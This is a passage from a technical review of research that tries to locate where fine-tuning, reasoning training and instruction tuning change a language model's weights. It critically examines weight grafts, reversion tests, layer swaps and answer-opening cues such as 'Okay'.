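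The grafts also did better on some unfamiliar data. On SNLI, a test of whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, the model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% and its graft scored 80.1%. The grafts had little or no advantage when the new data resembled the training data, as with two sets of film reviews.

Shrinking the whole delta is a useful comparison because it weakens the fine-tuning without selecting any weights. In one test of transfer between these kinds of task, the best shrunken model scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, while the best graft scored 84.2% and 80.0%. Most of the benefit on the new task therefore didn't depend on choosing particular weights, though the choice mattered more for keeping the original skill. On a different pair of datasets, shrinking the delta did better than grafting.

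### When small grafts fail

Panigrahi and colleagues found that, for small grafts, choosing the weights that moved most did much worse than learning which weights to graft. Grafting only the biases also failed, even though biases make up 0.1% of the model, ten times the size of the learned graft. Yet BitFit, which trains only the biases from the start, scored 87.8% on QNLI, nearly the same as full fine-tuning. Biases can therefore learn the task when they are the only weights trained, but ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill in other weights. The learned grafts drew mostly on the attention value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP and the normalisation layers, and for most tasks they were densest in the middle of the network.

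When the researchers set the unselected weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, no selection worked without retraining, even one that kept 90% of the network.

All the results so far come from plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for large language models, produced no small graft that performed well. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. This probably spreads the skill over many more weights, although Panigrahi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

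Adding an L1 penalty to fine-tuning brought the small grafts back. The penalty grows with the total absolute change in the weights, which discourages small, scattered changes. Because it alters the training itself, this result shows that a developer can make a skill sparse, but not that the skill was already sparse in the AdamW model trained without the penalty. However, training one model on eight tasks at once with AdamW produced localised grafts without a penalty, perhaps because the tasks had to share the network.

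The finding that a skill sits in 0.01% of the weights comes from small models trained with particular recipes. Showing that it holds for a large model trained with AdamW would require running the search on that model.

### Is learning a mask just more training?

The mask search uses gradient descent on labelled examples, so it may build a new solution out of the delta instead of finding the one that fine-tuning used. Even with only two permitted values per weight, a mask has a lot of freedom. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits, far more than the 8,192 bits in the labels of a two-class training set with 4,096 examples per class.

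Several results in the paper count against this objection. The grafts did not memorise their training data. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 100% on the QNLI training examples and about 88% on the test examples, a gap of 12 points, while a graft of about 5,000 weights had a gap of around one point. Masks learned from different samples of the same task also overlapped heavily, which would be unlikely if the search were picking arbitrary weights that happened to work.

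The AdamW failures also suggest that the search can't assemble a skill from just any delta, since it should then have succeeded with AdamW's. This evidence is not decisive, because AdamW may have left every weight too close to its base value for a few thousand of them to matter.

The graft also gave the same answer as the fine-tuned model on 88.9% of QNLI test items. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 76%. But some items are hard for any model, so two networks trained separately on this task would also agree more often than that. Agreement between two ordinary fine-tuning runs would be a better baseline.

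Panigrahi and colleagues retrained the selected weights from their pretrained values, keeping everything else fixed. This raised accuracy on QNLI from 84.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on SNLI from 80.1% to 66.4%. Selecting fine-tuned values and retraining the same weights evidently produce different models. The mask search is also a kind of training, though a much more limited one.

A stronger test would run the same 100-step search on a delta that should not contain the skill, such as one from an unrelated task or the original delta with its entries shuffled within each matrix. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the changes but assigns them to different weights. If these searches also produced hybrids that were accurate on held-out examples, the search itself would account for much of the original result. If they failed, the skill must already have been in the original delta.

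Researchers could also learn the mask on one fine-tuning run and apply it unchanged to a second run with a different random seed. If the mask still captured the skill, that would mean fine-tuning tends to put the skill in the same weights each time. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the skill might be in other weights in the second run.

Even a graft that passed these tests would show only that the selected weights are sufficient. The chart model kept its skill without its value and output changes, and RoBERTa might also keep its skill if all 8,500 selected weights were reset to their base values. Testing this takes little compute, and it would show whether these are the only weights that can carry the skill or just one of many sets that can.

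### Distance moved and effect

The distance a weight moved doesn't measure how sensitive the score is to that weight. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) examined how well distance predicts effect for whole layers. They repeated Zhang and colleagues' reset test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, but reset one convolutional layer at a time to its initial random weights instead of a whole block.

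Most layers tolerated the reset, but one convolution in the second stage did not. The pattern was similar with a different way of choosing the initial weights and with a different optimiser. Chatterji and colleagues then tried to identify the critical layers from properties of their weights. The distance between initial and final weights did not identify them, and neither did the spectrum of the weight matrices, which describes how strongly the matrices stretch their inputs in different directions.

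They proposed measuring how far a layer can travel back towards its initial weights before the network fails. For layer $i$, let $\theta_i^0$ be the initial weights and $\theta_i^F$ the final ones. A point on the straight line between them is

$$\theta_i^{\alpha} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is the trained layer and $\alpha = 0$ the full reset. At each point, they also add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the layer, to see whether the network works only at exact values or throughout a wider region. The layer's *criticality* is

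$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha,\,\sigma} \; \frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert \theta_i^F - \theta_i^0 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1 and the average training error has to stay below a chosen limit.

Suppose two layers have both moved a distance of 10. The first can go back nine-tenths of the way ($\alpha = 0.1$) and tolerate noise of 0.1, so its criticality is at most 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. The second can go back only a fifth of the way ($\alpha = 0.8$) and tolerates noise of 0.05, so its criticality is 0.64 × 100 / 0.0025 = 25,600. The network depends far more on the second layer, even though both moved the same distance.

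Chatterji and colleagues summed the criticality of all the layers in each of nine architectures, then compared the resulting ranking with how well each network generalised from its training images to new ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.55 on each of two image datasets. Ranking the networks by the total distance their weights moved gave 0.38 and 0.33. Distance is therefore also related to generalisation, but less closely, though nine architectures are too few to say precisely how much less.

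The sliding test would work equally well on a fine-tuned model, moving weights gradually back towards their base values instead of random ones. Unlike reverting the weights all at once, it would show whether a part stops working at the first step or only near the end.

### Restoring weights in a fine-tuned Llama model

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a reversion experiment in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with AdamW to answer factual questions from memory, such as where a person was born. Before training, they tested how often the base model completed each fact correctly, sampling ten completions for each of 21 phrasings. They then fine-tuned separate models on facts from each of five levels of familiarity.

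More data often made the model worse. When the training facts were ones the base model never completed correctly, the test score was 55.3% after training on 240 examples and 45.0% after training on 1,920. The score is an average over test questions from all five levels, so it mostly reflects knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues next reset weights to their pretrained values, starting with those that had changed most relative to their original size. The table shows the test scores of the models trained on 1,920 examples. Its last five columns group the models by how often the base model could complete their training facts.

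| Weights restored | Share of total relative change | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 10% | 87% | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

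Restoring a fifth of the weights improved all five models. Since that fifth accounts for over 90% of the total change, Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates do not contribute to the model's knowledge.

The 90% figure depends on the measure of change, which divides each weight's movement by its original size. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.53 has a relative change of 0.06. The first counts over thirty times as much, though it moved 1/1,500 as far. AdamW tends to move weights by similar amounts, so this ranking probably puts the weights that started closest to zero at the top. Restoring them removes most of the relative change but may remove much less of the delta.

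The bottom of the table also supports this. In the first model, restoring 60% of the weights instead of 40% removed only another 2.4% of the total relative change, but the score fell from 55.4% to 1.5%. By this measure, some of the smallest changes were the most necessary for the model's performance.

A hybrid model could score near 1% without having forgotten the facts, because most of them came from pretraining and the restored weights have their pretrained values. The base model had not learned to answer after the special markers used in the questions, and it tended to continue with filler words such as "the". With answers limited to 16 tokens, a hybrid that lost the trained answer format could fail almost every question. A mismatch between restored and fine-tuned weights could also cause the low score.

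The improvement from restoring 20% may also have come from undoing excess training in general. In the model trained on unfamiliar facts, restoring 40% of the weights brought the score to 55.4%, almost exactly what training on 240 examples had given without restoration. Restoring a random 20% of the weights, or scaling the whole delta down to 80%, would test this explanation. If either helped as much, the ranking by relative change would not have identified anything special about the weights it selected.

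Some of the changes that were undone had been useful. Restoring a fifth of the weights to their base values lowered the score of the model trained on unfamiliar facts from 16.6% to 15.2% on its own training questions. The loss is small, but this was the only model that had to learn entirely new facts, and the same restoration raised the other four models' scores on their training questions. On other tasks, restoring weights helped only slightly. Restoring 10% of them raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.7% to 59.6% and left a measure of summary quality unchanged.

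The restored weights were spread almost evenly over the network. About 80% were in the MLPs, which Ye and colleagues suggest as a target for more efficient training. But the MLPs hold about 81% of each layer's weights in this model, so an even spread would give nearly the same figure. Each of the 32 layers held between 2.8% and 3.8% of the restored weights, close to the 3.1% expected from an even spread.

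Restoring whole layers to their pretrained values had very uneven effects. The next table shows the scores after Ye and colleagues restored blocks of four layers. They apparently used the models trained on 240 examples, since the scores match those models' results elsewhere in the paper.

| Layers restored | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
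| 0–3 | 9.8 | 21.6 | 53.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 12–15 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| 28–31 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 34.7 | 50.8 | 47.3 |

Four of the five models collapsed when their first four layers were restored, although those layers contain only an eighth of the layer weights. Restoring four middle layers made almost no difference. Therefore, neither the number of weights restored nor their share of the total change predicts the damage well. The middle layers may still matter jointly, because Ye and colleagues restored only one block at a time.

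These experiments do not contradict the small grafts in RoBERTa. Restoring 60% of the weights in LLaMA-3-8B left 40% fine-tuned, and that 40% was not enough. But those weights had the smallest relative changes, and they had not been chosen by a search for the task. A learned mask on the same checkpoints might do far better.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes sparse updates, which suggests that it trains a small subnetwork, roughly 5% to 30% of the model. Verma disputes that description in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), using measurements from two training runs. One updated all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, and the other trained a low-rank adapter on a 32-billion-weight model.

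Verma counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in its matrix. No weight in either run met this condition. A subnetwork of 5% to 30% appears only with a lower cut-off, so its size depends on the cut-off chosen. In the fully trained model, the whole delta was about 0.1% of the length of the weight vector, so a typical weight moved about a tenth of the distance needed to count as changed. In the adapter run, the delta was about a seventh of that size. (The table labels these totals as percentages, but they fit its figures for separate matrix types only if read as plain fractions.)

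The two findings can both be true. If training makes small changes nearly everywhere, the larger ones will exceed a low cut-off and none will exceed a higher one. File formats also impose a cut-off. Many checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the nearest values to 0.02 are about 0.0001 away. If a weight of 0.02 changes by 0.1%, the difference is 0.00002, which is lost in rounding. A weight can therefore change during training and still be identical in the saved base and fine-tuned files.

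Swapping a weight is certain to have no effect only if its saved value is exactly the same in both models. Weights that changed by less than a researcher's cut-off may still matter, because small effects add up. If a billion weights each raised a score by a billionth of a point, together they would raise it by a whole point, yet a count of "changed" weights might include none of them.

Verma's fully trained model shows that a small delta can have large effects. Although it was trained on mathematics, its score on AIME competition problems fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering, averaged over three or four random seeds. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embeddings and output head, which the adapter could not change. A smaller 14-billion-parameter model trained with an adapter kept its score at 0.467, but the runs differed in more than which layers they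 could change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Returning only the embeddings and output head to their base values would test the explanation directly.

Verma leaves open whether the weights that moved furthest in these runs account for the change in behaviour. A mask with a fixed cut-off would select nothing, so it couldn't be used to test this. The book proposes taking the top 5%, 10% or 30% of weights by absolute movement. That always selects some weights, but the percentage is arbitrary, and when the change is spread across many weights, any large share of it may have some effect. The test would therefore need to compare the selected weights with equally large sets of random weights and of the weights that moved least.

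## Which parts carry training for reasoning?

Shao and Wu argue that one type of weight, the attention output matrix, is the most important part of a reasoning model and possibly the only part that carries its reasoning. They support this with weight swaps in a small model, selective training in two larger ones, and an ablation test.

### How precise is the original result?

The table shows how many AIME 2024 problems were solved after each swap from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Shao and Wu report no error bars, so the 95% intervals are calculated from the counts alone, using Wilson's method.

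| Model | Correct out of 30 | 95% interval | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2–21% | 2,421 |
| Base with output matrices copied | 6 | 10–37% | 5,418 |
| Base with query, key and value matrices copied | 0 | 0–11% | 2,058 |
| Base with MLP matrices copied | 0 | 0–11% | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 7 | 12–41% | 11,892 |

The main result is a gain of only four problems, so the recovery of 0.80 is very uncertain. In the most favourable case, the hybrid solved both of the problems the base model solved and four new ones. If the swap had no real effect and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four would be gains or all four would be losses.

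The two models that scored zero solved only two fewer problems than the base model, so the scores alone are weak evidence that those swaps did damage. The answers are better evidence. On the problem about a walk, the model with copied query, key and value matrices wrote readable text but made up the output of a computer program. The model with copied MLP matrices repeated itself and wrote longer answers than any other model, including the reasoning model, so length alone is not a sign of reasoning.

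The hybrids were also sensitive to prompt format. They often produced irrelevant or meaningless text through the chat interface, so Shao and Wu prompted them with plain text instead.

All of these swaps are retentions, so they do not test whether the reasoning model needs the changes to its output matrices. They also lack a comparison with a matched random subset.

### The missing gain at 7 billion weights

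In the 7-billion-weight pair, copying the output matrices no longer helped, but it still lengthened the answers and did not reduce accuracy. Copying the query, key and value matrices or the MLP matrices again did serious damage.

Shao and Wu suspect that diverging normalisation layers explain the missing gain. If that were the whole explanation, copying those layers along with the output matrices should have restored the gain, but the hybrid still failed to reason well. They suggest that the other base weights were incompatible with the new normalisation layers. That may be right, but it is hard to test with more swaps of the same kind, because their explanation now accounts for failure both with and without the copied layers. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the output matrices carry a tendency to write longer answers and the four extra problems solved at the smaller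 size were partly luck.

### Training only the output matrices

For larger models, Shao and Wu trained selected parts instead of swapping weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 14-billion-weight version on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions, and froze different parts in each run. Every run also trained the embeddings, the output head and the normalisation layers, because training failed to converge when the first two were frozen. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions.

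| Parts trained | AIME 2024, out of 30 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32 billion weights** | | | |
| None (starting model) | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and output head | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus attention output | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus query, key and value | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All weights | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% |
| **14 billion weights** | | | |
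| None (starting model) | 4 | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| Embeddings and output head | 4 | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| The same, plus attention output | 8 | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| The same, plus query, key and value | 7 | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| All weights | 8 | 87.2% | 53.0% |

Adding the output matrices made a large difference, and on AIME it matched full training at both model sizes. On the longer tests, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, it gave 77% and 33% of full training's gain at 32 billion weights, and 61% and 44% at 14 billion.

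Shao and Wu see signs of overfitting in the training loss of the fully trained models, and suggest that the MLPs memorised the examples. The test scores don't show that this hurt performance, since full training did at least as well as every other run on all three tests. The clearest disadvantage of full training was its speed. Training only the output matrices and the always-trained parts was more than three times as fast at 32 billion weights.

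Like any freezing experiment, these runs do not show where ordinary training puts the improvement, so they support a different claim from the swaps. Also, no run added only the MLPs or only the query, key and value matrices, either of which might have done just as well. Shao and Wu had the models to run a more direct test by copying the output matrices from the fully trained 32-billion-weight model into its starting model. The short training probably left those two models closer together than the pairs that DeepSeek's much longer training produced.

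### Disabling parts of a conversation model

The ablation test concerns conversation rather than reasoning. Shao and Wu disabled one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers, by setting it to zero or filling it with random numbers. They then judged the model's reply in a single conversation. The model still replied sensibly with its output matrices disabled, but disabling the query, key or any of the MLP matrices produced nonsense. Zeroing the value matrices left the reply sensible, while randomising them made it off-topic.

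From this they conjecture that output matrices handle reasoning and the other weights handle conversation. But zeroing the output matrices and zeroing the value matrices should produce the same network, since either change stops attention from adding anything to the residual stream. Zeroing the queries or keys instead makes all attention scores equal, so each position receives a plain average of everything before it. The test may therefore show only that a wrong signal from attention does more harm than no signal. It also can't show that the output matrices matter more for reasoning, because Shao and Wu did not test reasoning on these damaged models.

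### Copying whole layers

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, divided the network by layer instead. They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning-trained model. They copied every weight in a block of neighbouring layers from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one.

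To choose the layers, they compared how the base and reasoning-trained models process the same 87 problems from MATH-500. They recorded activations at 11 places in each layer and measured the similarity of every pair of places. For this they used centred kernel alignment, which is high when two places agree about which tokens resemble one another. A technique from brain imaging, diffusion-map embedding, then gave each place a coordinate, so that places with similar patterns of similarity received similar coordinates. After aligning the two models, Lee and colleagues averaged the coordinates within each layer $\ell$ and calculated how far the layer had shifted:

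$$|\Delta_\ell| = |g_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - g_\ell^{\text{base}}|$$

They smoothed these shifts and took the longest run of layers in which the shift was at least 70% of its peak. For the Llama model they raised the threshold to 85%, because 70% would have selected 15 of its 32 layers. The chosen blocks covered between 15% and 35% of each model.

A layer's shift was almost unrelated to how far its weights had moved, with a median rank correlation of −0.014. Averaged over three runs, blocks placed where the weights had moved most also made worse grafts in all 18 combinations of model and test. Chatterji and colleagues likewise found that the distance weights moved was a poor guide to a layer's effect in image classifiers.

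Lee and colleagues tested 85 graft positions across the six models, on the 87 problems and on AIME 2024 and 2025. They collected twelve answers to each AIME problem for each hybrid, which gives less noisy estimates than a single pass over thirty problems. The chosen blocks raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. Grafts tended to do better the more they overlapped the chosen block, and those with no overlap lowered accuracy on average. The chosen block beat the average of the other positions in all 18 comparisons, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only eight of them.

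Some of this advantage may come from avoiding the ends of the network, because an average over all other positions includes grafts at the ends. When Lee and colleagues copied layers from a reasoning model into a medical model, grafting the first layers reduced accuracy, and grafting the last eight often caused repetitive text.

### What the gains depended on

The choice of problems used to locate the block mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues repeated the search using AIME problems, then compared each chosen block with three random blocks elsewhere in the same model. Blocks located with the 87 easier problems beat the random average in five of six models. Blocks located with AIME 2024 did so in three models, and those located with AIME 2025 did so in one, even though these blocks were tested on the same AIME problems used to locate them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method works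 better with problems the model can mostly solve.

Gains also varied with the receiving model. The table shows accuracy from a single run on the 413 MATH-500 problems not used to choose the blocks. The last column is calculated with the recovery formula, using the instruction-tuned model in place of the base model.

| Model set | Instruction-tuned | With graft | Reasoning-trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
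| Ministral 3B | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 1.29 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 0.21 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% | No gain to recover |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 0.17 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | No gain to recover |

The graft closed only 10% to 21% of the gap where the reasoning-trained model was clearly better. The figure for Ministral 3B means little because the gap was only about ten problems. So these blocks contribute to reasoning, but most of the advantage either comes from other parts of the model or requires changing several parts at once.

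Longer answers do not fully explain the gains. Lee and colleagues made five of the instruction-tuned models keep writing by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On AIME 2024, this lowered the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 13.6% to 11.1% or less, while the graft raised it to 22.2%. But on the 87 easier problems, adding "Wait" did better than the graft in two of the five models.

Two further experiments swapped weights between a model and a version trained from it. In the first, Lee and colleagues took checkpoints from the supervised reasoning training of OLMo 3 7B and copied layers 8 to 14 into the base model. On the 87 problems, the gain rose from 0.4 points with the checkpoint from step 1,000 to 14.6 points with the one from step 20,000, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with the last two checkpoints. The later layers may have become less compatible with the base model as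 training went on, but the gains in single runs ranged from −4.6 to 24.1 points, so the decline needs confirmation.

The second experiment used UltraMedical, an 8-billion-weight Llama model with extra medical training. Copying its layers 13 to 18 into its instruction-tuned parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, a recovery of 0.66. Reverting those layers in UltraMedical to the parent's values changed accuracy from 73.0% to 73.8%, so it caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The chart model in CLIP also showed high recovery and no loss from reversion. A successful graft of reasoning layers might likewise not show whether the reasoning model needs them.

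### Comparing the two studies

| | Shao and Wu | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One type of matrix, in every layer | Every weight, in a block of layers |
| Receiving model | The base model of the reasoning model | An instruction-tuned model from the same family |
| Largest models swapped | 7 billion weights, without a gain | 14 billion weights, with mixed gains |
| Conclusion | Output matrices dominate reasoning | Certain middle or later layers help when copied whole |

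The swaps measure different things because the receiving models differ. Shao and Wu's delta comes from one stage of training. In Lee and colleagues' six main sets, the two parent models were trained separately from the same base model, so a graft adds the effects of reasoning training and removes those of instruction tuning in the same layers. They chose instruction-tuned receivers because these follow the prompt reliably, which reduces the risk that a graft only supplies the answer format.

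The conclusions are compatible because the masks overlap. A copied block includes its own output matrices, which could be responsible for the gain. However, the block grafts cast doubt on the inference, drawn from the smaller swaps, that changes to the MLPs are irrelevant to reasoning. Copying all the MLPs without their attention layers ruined Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but copying MLPs together with the adjacent attention and normalisation layers often helped. The collapse may therefore only show that MLPs work badly when separated from those layers.

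Copying whole blocks also raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.9% to 17.5%. Copying output matrices alone had stopped working at that size, but the receiving models differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A useful next experiment would split a successful block, copying only its output matrices into one hybrid and the rest of the block into another.

### Swapping the opening words

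Both studies measure whether a hybrid solves more problems. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that a model can solve many more problems without any change to its weights if its answer begins with the right words.

The experiment used OLMo 3 7B and a version of it after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One model wrote the opening of each answer, through the first blank line and the two tokens after it, and the other model continued from there. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with four answers per problem and standard errors of about 1.4 points.

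| | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model's opening** | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| **Trained model's opening** | 77.7% | 75.1% |

When given the trained model's opening, the base model did at least as well as the trained model alone. "Okay," followed the blank line in 99% of the trained model's answers. The base model was also about 78% accurate when given a fixed opening of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay".

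The other off-diagonal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model often starts with a single line break and a short answer, so it may have already given a wrong answer before the trained model took over. In a cleaner comparison that gave both models the same fixed opening, the base model scored 77.9% on MATH-500 and the trained model scored 75.3%.

The word has this effect because of the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late part of OLMo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this part of the training, an opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the same opening in the model trained on the original data.

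### A graft may carry a trigger

These results offer another explanation for a successful graft. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that a model starts its answer with opening $c$, and $a(c)$ its accuracy after that opening. Its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c p(c)\,a(c)$$

In the base OLMo model, 29% of answers began with a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a single line break, and 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% were correct 45.6% of the time, so overall accuracy was 41.5%. If a graft raised the share of answers beginning with a blank line to 90% and left the accuracy after each opening unchanged, overall accuracy would rise to about 67%. The grafted weights would then have triggered reasoning that the base model was already able to do.

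Weight changes can act in this way. Wang and colleagues report that an edit designed to make the cue more likely gave the base model a similar gain in accuracy. They also examined how their own reinforcement learning run changed the attention output and MLP down matrices. In later layers, the directions of change most active at the start of an answer pointed towards "Okay" and line breaks in both types of matrix. This analysis ignores computation in subsequent layers, so it shows what the changes favour but not their exact effect.

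The explanation is most plausible for the OLMo graft. Lee and colleagues' best checkpoint raised the base model's accuracy by 14.6 points on their 87 problems, while two fixed tokens raised it by 36 points on the full MATH-500 set, with a different prompt. A small shift towards "Okay" could therefore account for the graft's whole gain. A cue can help even models with complete post-training. With Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode switched off, it raised accuracy from 87.3% to 93.5%, more than the average gain from Lee and colleagues' grafts.

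The evidence is less direct for Shao and Wu's hybrid, whose base model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Wang and colleagues tested a larger relative, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best openings raised its accuracy by only two or three points, and the "Okay" opening lowered it. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the 1.5B model itself in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They took 29 school mathematics problems that it answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, at least one answer to each was correct. The model could already reach those solutions, though AIME problems are much harder.

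Answer format can also raise a model's score. In a related Qwen model, Du and colleagues found that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Training for 2,000 more steps improved the reasoning itself, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a grader that ignored format.

### How much the opening leaves unexplained

On harder tests, the opening accounts for less of OLMo's improvement. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem. The last column shows the recovery when the base model is given the cue.

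| Test | Base model | Base with cue | Trained model | Trained with cue | Recovery from cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 1.09 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 69.8% | 0.81 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 0.70 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 0.60 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 34.4% | 0.49 |

On AIME 2024, the test that Shao and Wu used, the cue recovers about half of the gain. The trained model still scores 11 points higher when both models start with the same words, so training changed more than how the model begins its answers. The exact share is uncertain because the test has only thirty problems, but all four of the harder tests show the same pattern.

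A researcher could test a graft the same way, by giving the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model the same effective opening and scoring them again. If the hybrid no longer beat the base model, the grafted weights had mainly changed how answers begin. If it still did better, especially on problems as hard as AIME, that would be much better evidence that the grafted weights carry part of the reasoning.

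## Which parts carry instruction following and newly learned facts?

Studies of instruction following and studies of newly learned facts place the effect of fine-tuning in different parts of the network, and they use different units and scores. An instruction such as "write in capital letters only" applies to every word of an answer, while a fact about two actors matters only when the model has to name one of them.

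### Swapping one head or one neuron

Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. They used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks were to avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put the answer in quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and write in capitals.

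Their neuron swaps cover all of a neuron's gate, up and down weights, but their head swaps cover only the query and output slices, leaving out keys and values. In the 3-billion-weight model, a head swap still covers about 786,000 weights, compared with 9,216 for a neuron swap.

The main score is the hybrid's similarity to an internal direction that represents the instruction. Sun and colleagues tried adding each layer's direction to the base model and chose the layer where this most improved obedience. By default, that was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest. They used half of the data to extract the directions and the other half for the swaps.

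They also checked which vocabulary words each direction favoured. At layer 20 of the smallest model, the direction for quotation marks favoured "quote" and "quotation", and the one for sections favoured "section". For some other tasks, the favoured words were harder to interpret.

### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

Sun and colleagues ranked the components once by weight swaps and once by activation patching between the two models. On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave high ranks to attention heads in the middle layers and some neurons near them, while weight swaps gave high ranks to neurons in the early layers. Few components ranked highly on both lists.

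They then disabled whole groups, or restored them by giving them their fine-tuned weights in the base model. Disabling a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. This is consistent with the early neurons producing a signal from the instruction and the middle heads passing it on. The middle heads also attend more to the words of the instruction after fine-tuning.

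For the layers after the direction, Sun and colleagues scored each hybrid by how closely its next-token probabilities matched the fine-tuned model's. Neurons again had large effects in both tests, while heads recovered little. The researchers conclude that the late neurons turn the signal into the words of the answer.

The comparison between heads and neurons is uneven. Across the six tasks, Sun and colleagues restored the same percentages of heads and neurons, from 1% to 5%. But in the smallest model, 5% of the neurons hold four times as many weights as the query and output slices of 5% of the heads. Some of the neurons' advantage could come from this difference, and some from leaving out the heads' value matrices.

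The researchers used a tracing test to look for a link between the early neurons and the middle heads. For each of the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching, they calculated which change to the head's input would most increase the direction score. They then ranked earlier neurons by how much their weight changes shifted the input in that way, and compared the top 200 with the neurons they had selected using weight-swap scores.

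| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average overlap over 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 37% |

These are averages over the six tasks, and chance overlap would be well under 1%. But the two rankings are not independent. Both come from multiplying the same delta by a gradient that leads to the same direction score, so they would overlap somewhat even if the heads had no special role.

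Within a neuron, the gate and up weights mattered more than the down weights. Scores based on the gate weights alone or the up weights alone reproduced much of the full neuron ranking, while scores based on the down weights reproduced much less of it. The gate and up weights determine when a neuron activates, and the down weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing when existing neurons activate.

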